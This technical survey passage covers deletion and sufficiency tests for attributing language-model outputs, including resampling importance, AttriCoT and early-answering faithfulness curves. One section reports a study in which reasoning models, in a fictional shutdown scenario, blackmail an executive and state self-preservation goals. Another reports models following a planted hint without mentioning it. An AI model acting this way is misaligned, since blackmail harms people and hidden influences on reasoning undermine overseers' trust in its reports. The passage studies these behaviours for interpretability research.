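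Measures of text similarity have length problems too. ROUGE-L, a common one, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, then combines the fraction of each text that the series makes up into an F1 score. A 20-word answer that contains all of a 5-word original scores only 0.4, because the shared words make up all of the original but a quarter of the answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of marking answers as correct and checked them against human ratings of 450 answers. Measures based on word overlap or embeddings often depended on length, and language models acting as judges depended on it least.

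They also prove that a shared bias does more damage than random error. If an uncertainty score and the measure used to test it both depend on length, the test systematically favours or penalises that score. The same could happen to an attribution fitted to ROUGE-L. It would rank "explain in detail" highly because deleting that phrase shortens the answer, and a deletion test that also used ROUGE-L would confirm the ranking.

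### Checking only the outcome

If the question concerns one word or answer, the tester can ignore the rest of the output, whatever its length. For example, Conti and colleagues test whether the gender of a translated word changes when they remove parts of the audio and have the model translate again. Coverage is the share of cases in which the new translation contains either the original word or its opposite-gender form. The flip rate is the share of those covered cases in which the gender changed.

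Their French experiment used 975 words. After they removed the 5% of the sound that their method ranked highest, more than 70% of the feminine words still covered had become masculine. Masculine words changed gender much less often, and the rate levelled off at about 30%. The researchers suggest that the model uses the masculine by default, which would leave no sound feature to remove.

The flip rate cannot be interpreted without coverage. With an older scoring formula, coverage dropped below 20% after only 2% of the sound was removed, so that formula had mostly found features the model needs to produce the word at all. With the new formula, coverage was still above 30% after 20% of the sound was removed. Even so, at 30% coverage, a flip rate of 70% means that only 21% of all the words flipped.

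### When the deletion changes the length

Suppose the question about the bridge ends with "explain in detail", and deleting these words raises the chance of stopping at each step from 0.05 to 0.10. When the model continues, its next-token probabilities are unchanged. The mean length, counting the stop as a step, is one divided by the chance of stopping, so it falls from 20 steps to 10. The share of outputs longer than 13 steps falls from 51% to 25%.

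A divergence between whole outputs includes this change. Since each step consists of a decision to stop or continue and then a choice of token, its KL divergence has two parts:

KL(step) = KL(stop decision) + P(continue) × KL(next token, given that the model continues)

In this example, the stop decision contributes 0.0167 nats per step and the choice of token contributes nothing. Over an average of 20 steps, the total is 0.33 nats, almost as much as the 0.37 for deleting the opening date. A tester who reports only the total can't tell a shorter answer from one with different wording, so testers should report the two parts separately.

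Scoring only the stop decision can still miss effects on length. Fucci and colleagues found that their models predicted the end of a sentence from the preceding full stop or similar mark rather than from the sound. Re-scoring keeps that mark in the prefix, so the probability of stopping may barely change even if the model would have stopped elsewhere when generating a new output. The tester should therefore also compare the lengths of newly generated outputs.

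Changes in length can reverse a conclusion. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, training Gemma-3-12B to follow instructions reduced its effective number of choices per step in stories from 8.68 to 2.16, but the entropy of the whole output rose by 29% because the trained model's stories were longer.

Length also affects simple outcomes, such as whether an output mentions the ferry. If each continuing step has a 5% chance of mentioning it, the shorter answers reduce the share of outputs that do from 49% to 31%. Comparing outputs of similar length, as *UMAS* does, is a useful check, but it doesn't fully separate length from content because the outputs that remain long after the deletion may be unusual.

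### Outputs that reach the length limit

Most experiments set a maximum output length. With a limit of ten steps, the mean lengths in the example become 8.0 and 6.5, so most of the difference disappears. The limit cuts short 60% of the original outputs and 35% of the perturbed ones.

A length limit can also make a change in length look like a change in content. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90% of the outputs it finishes, with or without a certain sentence, but deleting the sentence makes its reasoning longer. If the share of unfinished outputs rises from 2% to 30%, the measured success rate falls from 88% to 63%. The tester might conclude that the model needs the sentence to find the answer, when it only needs a higher length limit.

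Discarding unfinished outputs is risky because it removes the longest ones, which may also be the hardest. It is better to count "unfinished" as a separate outcome, or to raise the token limit and let the model continue. The experiments with Gemma used a limit of 4,000 tokens. The researchers show that such a limit can only lower the measured entropy, and found that very long outputs were rare enough for the error to be small.

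The length limit also affects re-scoring, because an output that reaches it has no end-of-sequence token to score. Adding one would measure the probability of a token that the model did not generate.

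## What happens when an early change alters everything after it?

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for every later step, so a changed token at step 5 can alter everything after it. Suppose a tester deletes a sentence from the prompt and uses shared-noise sampling, which gives the original and perturbed runs the same random draws. The two outputs are then identical until the deletion changes a token. If the probability of that is 1% at each step, two 200-token outputs match completely only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

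Two outputs that diverge can still reach the same answer. A model that starts with "The opening was in" instead of "The bridge opened in" can go on to give 1931 and an age of 70. For long outputs, a tester therefore needs to know both how soon the two runs diverge and how often they reach the same answer.

### The theory of compounding errors

Researchers have studied this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. The recordings cover only situations that the expert got into, so after its first mistake the program may face unfamiliar situations and make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting loss in performance that grows with the square of the number of steps.

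Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound. Let ε be the average probability per step that the learner departs from the expert's action in the situations the expert meets. If each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, then

extra cost of the learner ≤ T²ε

The chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε, and a mistake can raise the cost of the whole run by at most T, so the expected extra cost is at most T²ε. It also can't exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. The paper attributes the T² to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake.

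Some tasks really do produce quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which a predictor that always reads the correct previous output makes an error with probability ε. When it reads its own outputs instead, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, this comes to about 18 mistakes, compared with 0.2 under teacher forcing.

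The growth is only linear if mistakes are easy to repair. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε, with ε now measured in the situations the learner itself reaches. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is.

A hypothetical process shows how much it matters whether a run can return to its original path. At each step, a run on the path leaves it with probability 0.001. In one version, a run that has left never returns. In the other, it returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

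| Length of the run | Expected steps off the path, no return | Expected steps off the path, with return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 3.9 |

Doubling the length nearly quadruples the first number but only doubles the second.

### When the quadratic bound does not apply

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the length of the task can drop out of the bound altogether. They assume that the learner trains on log-probabilities, as language models do, and that some setting of its parameters reproduces the expert exactly. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, and a total reward between 0 and R, they prove that

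lost reward ≤ 4R × Σ_y (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

where P and Q are the expert's and the learner's distributions over complete trajectories. The sum is twice the square of the Hellinger distance. It shrinks in proportion to the number of recordings, and its bound doesn't depend on length as long as the learner uses the same parameters at every step.

The proof relies on the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once. This probability is the same along the expert's trajectories as along the learner's, because the two coincide up to the first disagreement. Counting whole trajectories avoids the extra factor of T that comes from adding up errors step by step.

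The guarantee is weaker for experts that act at random. If every step can earn a reward, the number of recordings needed may again grow with the square of the task's length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's loss did not grow with the length of the task, but it did when the task was closing a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to longer series requiring a more complex expert.

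Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no setting of the parameters reproduces the expert, training on next-token prediction can give a model whose error, relative to the best model available, grows at least in proportion to the sequence length. They prove that every training objective that sums a loss over tokens has this problem in the worst case.

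### What carries over to a deletion test

We can apply this theory to a deletion test by treating the model with the original prompt as the expert and the same model with the perturbed prompt as the learner. The counting arguments still hold if both runs use greedy decoding or the same random draws. An answer can change only if the outputs differ somewhere, so the probability that it changes is at most Tε. This bound is linear in the length because the final answer counts only once. The quadratic bound applies if the tester instead counts the tokens that differ.

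Neither bound is much help for long outputs. With a 1% chance of separating at each of 200 steps, 87% of the pairs differ somewhere, so the bounds allow almost any change in the answer. They are more useful when deletions have tiny effects: if ε is 0.0001, at most 2% of the answers can change over the same 200 steps.

The learning guarantees do not carry over. Foster and colleagues can expect P and Q to be close because the learner was trained to match the expert. Nobody trained the model to write the same answer without the sentence that gives the opening date, and it may be unable to. The argument also fails when runs are sampled independently, because even two runs on the same prompt soon produce different text.

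The theory therefore leaves open how often language models recover, which only experiments can settle. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the language models of the time lost some quality when they continued from their own text, but that the loss did not grow with the length of the prefix. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disturbed the written reasoning of several open models in seven ways, on tasks from mathematics, science and logic. The models usually recovered, larger ones more reliably, but they recovered less well from early disturbances.

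Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. Most of the interventions led to such expressions, but paraphrasing the models' reasoning made them rarer and lowered accuracy. Rewording alone can therefore affect the answer by making the model less likely to catch an error.

### Resampling from each sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects its final answer. They keep the text before the sentence, let the model write everything from that point on, and repeat this 100 times. They compare these answers with those from 100 runs that also keep the sentence itself. Resampling importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers:

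resampling importance = KL( answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it )

The model often writes the same thing again, so counterfactual importance uses only the runs in which the replacement has a different meaning. A replacement counts as different if the cosine similarity between its sentence embedding and the original's is below 0.8.

The toy generator from the bridge example, which writes "It opened in 1931" 90% of the time, shows how resampling importance differs from counterfactual importance. With that sentence in place, the probability of "70" is 0.99. If the model writes the sentence again, the probability is 0.892, because it usually chooses 1931 again. Among the runs where it chooses a different date, the probability is 0.01. Resampling importance is therefore 0.16 nats, and counterfactual importance is 4.50 nats.

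Resampling importance measures how far a sentence moved the answer from what the model would have done on average, while counterfactual importance measures how much the answer depends on the model saying this sentence rather than something else. Du and colleagues draw the same distinction and choose the comparison with the model's average behaviour, but they use the signed change in an answer's probability instead of KL.

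Bogdan and colleagues applied their method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on ten hard mathematics questions that it answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect response to each question. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty, for example by reconsidering an earlier step, had the highest counterfactual importance, while calculations had less. The pattern also appeared in the smaller R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

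Calculations scored highest when the researchers instead stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately. The two results are compatible, because a calculation may supply the number for the answer even though an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost certain. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its 13th sentence to convert the number to decimal first. That sentence sharply raised the share of runs that reached the correct answer, 19. Forcing an answer right after that sentence didn't reveal its importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

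The method takes a lot of computation. The responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. If each new run generates half a response on average, testing every sentence of one response 100 times takes about 14,400 runs and 30 million tokens. Ignoring sentences after the point where more than 98% of runs gave the same answer saved some of this computation.

Counterfactual importance is also unreliable for sentences that the model nearly always repeats. In the toy example, only about 10 of the 100 runs would give a different date, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates vary widely when fewer runs differ. They did not examine cases where the model omits a sentence and then writes it a few sentences later.

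### When removed content comes back

Suppose the model replaces "It opened in 1931" with "I should check the text for a date", then writes "It opened in 1931" as its next sentence. The replacement has a different meaning, so the run counts towards counterfactual importance. But the date is still in the reasoning, so it appears less important than it is.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistently content returns. Their resilience score works as follows:

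1. Generate new text from the position of the target sentence.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, add one to the score and generate again from that sentence.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or at a fixed maximum.

A revised importance score then uses only the runs in which the content never returns:

revised importance = KL( answers when the content never appears ‖ answers with the sentence )

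One study tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, in a fictional scenario where an AI system learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The study collected 20 responses per model that ended in blackmail and generated 100 new runs from each sentence in those responses.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their revised importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.003 nats means no outcome's probability changed by more than 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The original counterfactual importance was roughly equal for all sentence types, so accounting for content that returns changed the conclusion.

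Macar and colleagues present this as suggestive evidence that the models' statements about survival did not drive the blackmail. The evidence covers only those statements, because a tendency towards self-preservation could affect a model's decision without appearing in the text, and deleting sentences would not remove it.

The revised score also has a weakness, because the runs in which the content never returns are not a random sample. Suppose the model mentions the opening date again in 80% of runs, and most of the other 20% end with a statement that it can't answer. The revised score compares answers from that 20% with answers from ordinary runs, so part of the difference may come from whatever led to those statements. If the 20% had instead found the age by another route, the date would seem not to matter. A tester should report what share of the runs the score is based on.

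### Foreign sentences and the model's own

A researcher can also insert a sentence instead of removing one, such as an expression of doubt, and see whether the answer changes. Macar and colleagues call an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model continue from the chosen position many times and kept the continuations that expressed the intended meaning. Their off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another model or a different response by the same model.

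In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, off-policy sentences had little effect on the final decision. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated the behaviour. The next table shows the share of insertions that did not affect the text immediately after them.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
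| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, different response | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The models ignored foreign sentences more often than their own in the two decision scenarios. In mathematics they ignored their own sentences most often, yet resampled sentences still had the largest average effect on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context, so a handwritten one works in almost any context.

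A weak effect from a handwritten sentence is poor evidence that its content doesn't matter, since the model may have ignored the sentence because it didn't fit. Resampling avoids this problem, but it can only supply sentences the model would write itself. If the model never expresses doubt at a certain point, testing the effect of doubt there requires a sentence from another source.

### Measuring effects on the text as written

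Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid generating new text. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences, and asks how much each unit contributed to every later one in the response that the model actually wrote. It removes one unit at a time and re-scores the rest. The score of a later unit is its average log-probability per token, which the method models as a sum:

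score of unit t = constant + Σ (weight of unit s for unit t) × (1 if unit s is present, 0 if not)

The sum runs over all earlier units s, including those in the prompt. If the tester removes only one unit at a time and fits the weights without a penalty, each weight equals the drop in unit t's score when unit s is missing. The linear model becomes useful when the tester also removes pairs of units.

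One run of the model scores all later units. For a prompt of 6 sentences and a response of 144, this method takes about 150 runs over existing text, while resampling would need 14,400 new continuations. The runs produce a table of every unit's effect on every later unit, which shows the structure of the reasoning as well as what led to the answer.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five data sets. They removed up to a fifth of the earlier units, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how far the log-probability of a later unit fell. The closest competitor was another method from *Thought Anchors*, which keeps the text fixed and blocks the model's attention to one sentence at a time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's area under the curve was between 3% and 19% larger than that of the competitor's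 better version. On logic puzzles the two methods were nearly equal, and the competitor scored slightly higher on one model. Adding an equal number of pair removals improved AttriCoT's results on GSM8K by less than 1%.

This is good evidence that AttriCoT predicts the effect of deletions on a fixed text. The test is partly circular, like ContextCite's evaluation, because it measures nearly the same quantity as the method does. The result is also not evidence that AttriCoT is better than resampling, because Wei and colleagues left resampling out of the comparison.

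The scores from Wei and colleagues also add to earlier experimental findings on the prompt's influence. This influence was strong at the start of a response and then fell, but it rose again between roughly the middle and four fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models were checking a result against the question. A single figure for the prompt's share would not show this later rise.

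### Total and direct effects

Resampling measures the total effect of a step, including any way later steps pass it on or compensate for it. AttriCoT measures the step's direct effect on the later text, which is held fixed. Suppose a model writes: "The text should give the date. It opened in 1931. 2001 minus 1931 is 70. So the bridge was 70 years old." The table gives invented results for two of these steps. The middle columns show drops in log-probability with the later text fixed, and the last column shows the probability of "70" when the model replaces the step and regenerates the text after it.

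| Step removed | Drop for the next step | Drop for the final answer | Probability of "70" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The text should give the date" | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.90 to 0.50 |
| "It opened in 1931" | 2.50 | 0.01 | 0.90 to 0.88 |

Removing the date from the fixed text makes the subtraction hard to predict, so the date's direct effect is large. Its total effect is small because the model can reread the date in the prompt. The plan has almost no direct effect because the steps that carry it out are still in the text. But without the plan, the model may guess the bridge's age from its style, so the plan's total effect is large. Both steps have almost no direct effect on the final answer because the subtraction already contains "70".

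*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports this kind of redundancy. When the researchers changed a single step and left the rest of the reasoning in place, the model could still find the correct answer from the other steps, even when the changed step was important. They then tested groups of steps instead.

Bogdan and colleagues compared total and direct effects between pairs of sentences. For the total effect, they measured how much a sentence raised the probability that a later one would appear in some form. For the direct effect, they blocked attention to the sentence. The rank correlation between the two effects averaged only 0.20, though it was positive in 19 of 20 responses. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where an effect has fewer intermediate steps to pass through. Sampling noise accounts for some of the disagreement.

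Macar and colleagues argue that a single response is not enough to support causal claims, because the model could have written many others. Wei and colleagues reply that a user who sees one response may want an explanation of that response, whereas resampling explains a distribution. Each position is right for the question it addresses. Deletion tests on the prompt are usually meant to determine whether the model would still have reached its answer, which requires measuring the total effect. Direct effects are better for finding which earlier sentence a particular claim depends on. Methods such as CAGE, which add up direct effects along chains, can recover some of the indirect influence, but they don't account for the model's ability to write a different continuation.

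Combining the two can also show where in the output a part of the prompt has its effect. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each one, chose a response that followed the hint without mentioning it. Then they deleted the hint, kept the first few sentences of the response and let the model continue, 100 times for each number of sentences kept. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, which still affected the answer after the hint was deleted.

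Re-scoring the answer with all of this reasoning in place would hide the hint's effect, just as the stored answer about the bridge hid the effect of the opening date. In a related experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose names suggested different genders and ethnicities. On average, the choice of sentences in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision. That figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence than the resampling results.

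### What to plot

A tester who has stored the random draws can find the position of the first difference with only one extra run of the model. The tester re-scores the original output under the perturbed prompt, adds the stored draws to the log-probabilities and finds the first position where a different token has the highest total. The prefixes are identical up to that point, so a newly generated output would separate from the original exactly there. Plotting the share of pairs still identical at each step shows whether the deletion acts early or late. With shared draws, two runs on the same prompt should separate only through rounding errors, so even an unimportant deletion will look different from that baseline.

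Plotting the divergence at each step of the stored output shows the size of the direct effects. A single tall peak suggests that the deleted sentence supplied one fact, while a low, steady curve suggests a change of style or many small effects. To include indirect effects, the tester can let the model finish the output from several points in each run and plot the probability of the final answer at each point. Two runs whose wording first differs at step 10 may have nearly the same curve, or their curves may diverge only at step 150, when one run makes a calculation error.

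The share of runs that recover should be compared with how often unrelated outputs agree by chance. If the model answers "70" in 90% of runs with either prompt, two unrelated outputs agree 82% of the time. Suppose 87 of 100 pairs separate, and 78 of those 87 (90%) still give the same answer. Only the excess over 82% suggests that runs keep something in common after they separate. The tester should also report recovery separately for early and late separations, since the models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered less well from early changes.

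## When is part of the input sufficient for a generated output?

In a sufficiency test, the tester keeps only part of the input and checks whether the output is preserved. A classifier's output is preserved if the probability of its class stays high. A generator's output can be preserved in more than one sense, and the same part of the input can be sufficient in one sense but not another.

### Three definitions

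Let x be the full input, y the original output and x_S the input reduced to the parts in a set S. The tester can call S sufficient if it preserves any of the following:

- the next token, meaning that after the original prefix the likeliest token given x_S is the one the model wrote
- the original output, meaning that log p(y | x) − log p(y | x_S) stays below a small tolerance
- the outcomes, meaning that the total variation between the outcome distributions for x and x_S stays below a small tolerance

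Suppose the context about the bridge contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931" and a misprinted caption, "Opening day, 1913". A user asks how old the bridge was in 2001, and the model replies with a single token. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Context kept | "70" | "88" | "unclear" | Drop in log-probability of "70" | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
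| sentence and caption | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| sentence only | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.46 | 0.35 |
| nothing | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Every row, even the empty context, is sufficient under the first definition because "70" remains the most likely token. The sentence alone also meets the second definition because it makes "70" more probable than before. It fails the third because the model answers "88" about a third of the time when given the full context, and the sentence can't account for those answers. A developer also needs the caption to find out where the wrong answers come from.

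The third definition is not simply stricter than the second, because the outcome can stay the same even when a change of wording makes the original output improbable.

### Greedy rationalisation

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, applied the first definition to language models and translation models. For each token y_t, they look for the smallest set of earlier tokens from which the model still predicts y_t:

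minimise |S| subject to argmax p(· | y_S) = y_t

They call this set a rationale. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for long texts. Their approximation, greedy rationalisation, builds the set one token at a time:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each remaining token, and keep the one that gives y_t the highest probability.
3. Repeat step 2 until y_t is the model's likeliest prediction.

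In one example, the model has predicted "bark" and the rationale so far contains only "dogs". The probability of "bark" is 0.41 after adding "loud", 0.13 after adding "hungry", 0.04 after adding "The" and 0.03 after adding "and", so "loud" is the next word added to the rationale.

Ordinary language models handle such fragments badly. When GPT-2 receives only the word "the" from somewhere in the middle of a text, its top prediction for the next word is "the" again. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned their models on texts with missing words, so the rationales explain the fine-tuned models rather than the original ones.

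One experiment used passages in which a traveller lands in Japan, mentions an irrelevant dream and then names the capital. The researchers compared greedy rationalisation with six methods based on gradients or attention, adding tokens in the order each method gave until the model made its original prediction again. Greedy rationales averaged 7.1 tokens, while the other methods' averages ranged from 14.5 to 38.0. On 40 examples for which the researchers found the shortest possible rationale, greedy rationales were 1.2 times that length and the others were 2.6 to 7.4 times.

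Greedy rationalisation has an advantage in this comparison because it searches directly for short rationales. The irrelevant dream provides a more independent check. 43% of the greedy rationales contained none of its words, compared with at most 13% for any other method. For translation, the researchers joined unrelated pairs of sentences and counted how often a rationale included source words from the wrong sentence. The average was 0.12 for greedy rationales and between 0.40 and 6.25 for the others.

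On 107 story passages, greedy rationales also agreed best with the words human annotators had chosen. But average attention agreed better when the comparison stopped after five tokens. Its top-ranked tokens included a few relevant words, but restoring the prediction took many more tokens.

A rationale explains one token, and under the first definition it can be almost empty when the model can guess that token. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025), which explains the outputs of models that read images, also searches greedily but adds a second term to the objective. This term measures how far the token's probability falls when the selected image regions are removed.

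### Shrinking a prompt by re-generation

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, look for a sufficient part of a prompt by generating new outputs. Their prompt contains 1,749 characters of worked examples that show a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They shorten the examples by delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the smallest input that still triggers a bug. It splits the text into pieces and checks whether any single piece is enough. If not, it tries leaving out one piece at a time, and if that fails too, it splits the text more finely. It accepts a cut only if the model still writes the same formulas for two test tasks in two runs.

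Across six models and two temperatures, the method removed an average of 65.3% of the characters, with a range of 38.4% to 87.3%. It mostly kept labels and formulas and removed ordinary prose.

This test compares formulas and ignores other changes in the output, so it is close to the third definition. However, two runs are too few to show that the distribution of outcomes is unchanged. At the higher temperature of 0.5, a shortened prompt that produces the right formulas 70% of the time would pass both runs 49% of the time. The search tries many cuts, so it is likely to accept some cuts by luck. A tester should check the final prompt again with more fresh outputs.

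### Why an insertion curve doesn't start at zero

To draw an insertion curve for a generated response, Yuan and colleagues start with a blurred image and a question whose words they have replaced with padding. They then restore the input in up to 20 groups, starting with the highest attributions. But a model can sometimes answer correctly before the tester restores anything. It may have memorized the answer during training, and a random guess on a question with four options is right 25% of the time.

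A raw score therefore credits the kept input with answers the model would have given anyway. Trinh and colleagues correct for this by measuring accuracy A under four conditions: no context, the full context, only the k highest-ranked passages, and everything except those passages. Their two scores are

share recovered = (A(top k only) − A(none)) / (A(full) − A(none))

share lost = (A(full) − A(without top k)) / (A(full) − A(none))

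Sufficiency is measured on a scale from accuracy with no context to accuracy with the full context. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no context, 90% with all of it and 75% with only the top passage. The top passage preserves 83% of the full-context accuracy, but it recovers only 35 of the 50 percentage points that the context adds, or 70%.

Trinh and colleagues applied these scores to their cybersecurity test, which has 1,987 questions with six passages of context each. For Qwen3 32B before fine-tuning, the passage that ContextCite ranked first recovered 57% of the gain, but removing it lost only 7%, because the other passages could supply much of the same information. TracLLM's top three passages recovered the whole gain, and removing them lost 44%.

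Like rescaled deletion curves, these shares become unreliable when the context barely improves accuracy. For Llama 3 8B, all 18 published shares for three of the four attribution methods are multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding. This suggests that the full context raised accuracy very little, so different results on a few questions could have changed the ranking of the methods.

The change in attributions after fine-tuning, described earlier, was large. Each method's rankings from before and after overlapped by between 0.34 and 0.56, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings and the top ranks count most. The researchers also adapted each method to label passages as known from training or new to the model. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

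That failure is not surprising, since a low score shows only that the model didn't need the passage. If the floor shows that the model answers correctly without any context, a low score for a relevant passage probably means the model answered from memory.

### The best and worst possible scores

Rescaling scores between the floor and the ceiling does not make them comparable across models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two simple models that add up the contributions of four features, using attributions that are exactly right for both. Comprehensiveness is the average drop when features are removed in order from highest attribution score to lowest, and sufficiency is the average drop when they are removed in the reverse order.

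| Contributions of the features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The second model gets better scores only because it relies mostly on one feature. Both models' outputs are already 1 with all features and 0 with none, so rescaling by floor and ceiling would change nothing.

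Edin and colleagues instead compare each score with the best and worst scores that any order of removal could achieve:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

Both models then reach a comprehensiveness of 1. On real classifiers, the highest possible score varied widely. For short Yelp reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

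Normalisation mainly affects comparisons between models. *Normalized AOPC* reports that, on a set of news articles, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was only 0.25 for ranking models but 0.90 for ranking attribution methods. A tester who compares attributions on a single model can usually skip normalisation.

Finding the limits exactly requires trying every order of removal. The researchers approximate them with a beam search, which extends only the B most promising orders at each step and takes about B × N² runs for N features. They tested it only on classifiers. For a generator with 20 input sentences and B = 5, it would take about 2,000 runs per prompt, which is feasible with re-scoring. Generating 50 new outputs per run would bring the total to 100,000. The search would also tend to pick orders whose samples happened to score unusually high or low, which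 would push the two limits too far apart.

### Early-answering curves

Sufficiency tests can also measure how much of a model's written reasoning is enough for its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and prompt the model to answer immediately. They plot how often this early answer matches the one the model gives after its full reasoning. The plot is an insertion curve over the generated sentences, but it doesn't test a ranking of them because they are added in the order the model wrote them.

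The experiment used a model with 175 billion parameters and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning, usually three to six sentences long, for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The area over the curve is larger when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
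|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The ARC Easy curve starts near its maximum because the model can answer almost every question without reasoning. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but rarely improved overall accuracy, so a model's answers can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't make them more accurate.

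*LIFT* includes a re-scoring version, which measures how much the log-probability of the original answer drops when step i and everything after it are missing:

log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

This version can detect a gradual rise in confidence before the likeliest answer changes.

Guessing can also raise the start of the curve. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) found that small models often gave the same answer with and without reasoning because they tended to choose one particular letter. To correct for this, the researchers divided the share of matching answers by the share of questions on which a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. This made the small models look much less unfaithful, but the corrected score had a strong positive correlation with accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared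 with 0.025 before), which the researchers took as a reason to doubt the measure. Part of the correlation probably comes from the correction itself. A model that can identify the correct answer chooses a different letter when that answer moves, which lowers the denominator and raises the score.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that, in much larger models, the starting point depends on the difficulty of the task. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, early answers predicted the final one well from the beginning. Much of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary for the answer, although its content may still have been correct. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, early answers predicted the final one at near-chance rates at first, and better as the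 reasoning went on.

Text can appear sufficient for an answer even when the model doesn't need it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether a single sentence of reasoning was enough to recover the answer. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, one sentence was enough in 98.2% of cases, and removing one changed the answer in only 0.1%. The model could probably judge the review without any reasoning, so the 98.2% is little evidence that each sentence contained the information the model needed. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also warns that reasoning can look sufficient when the model answers directly from the prompt.

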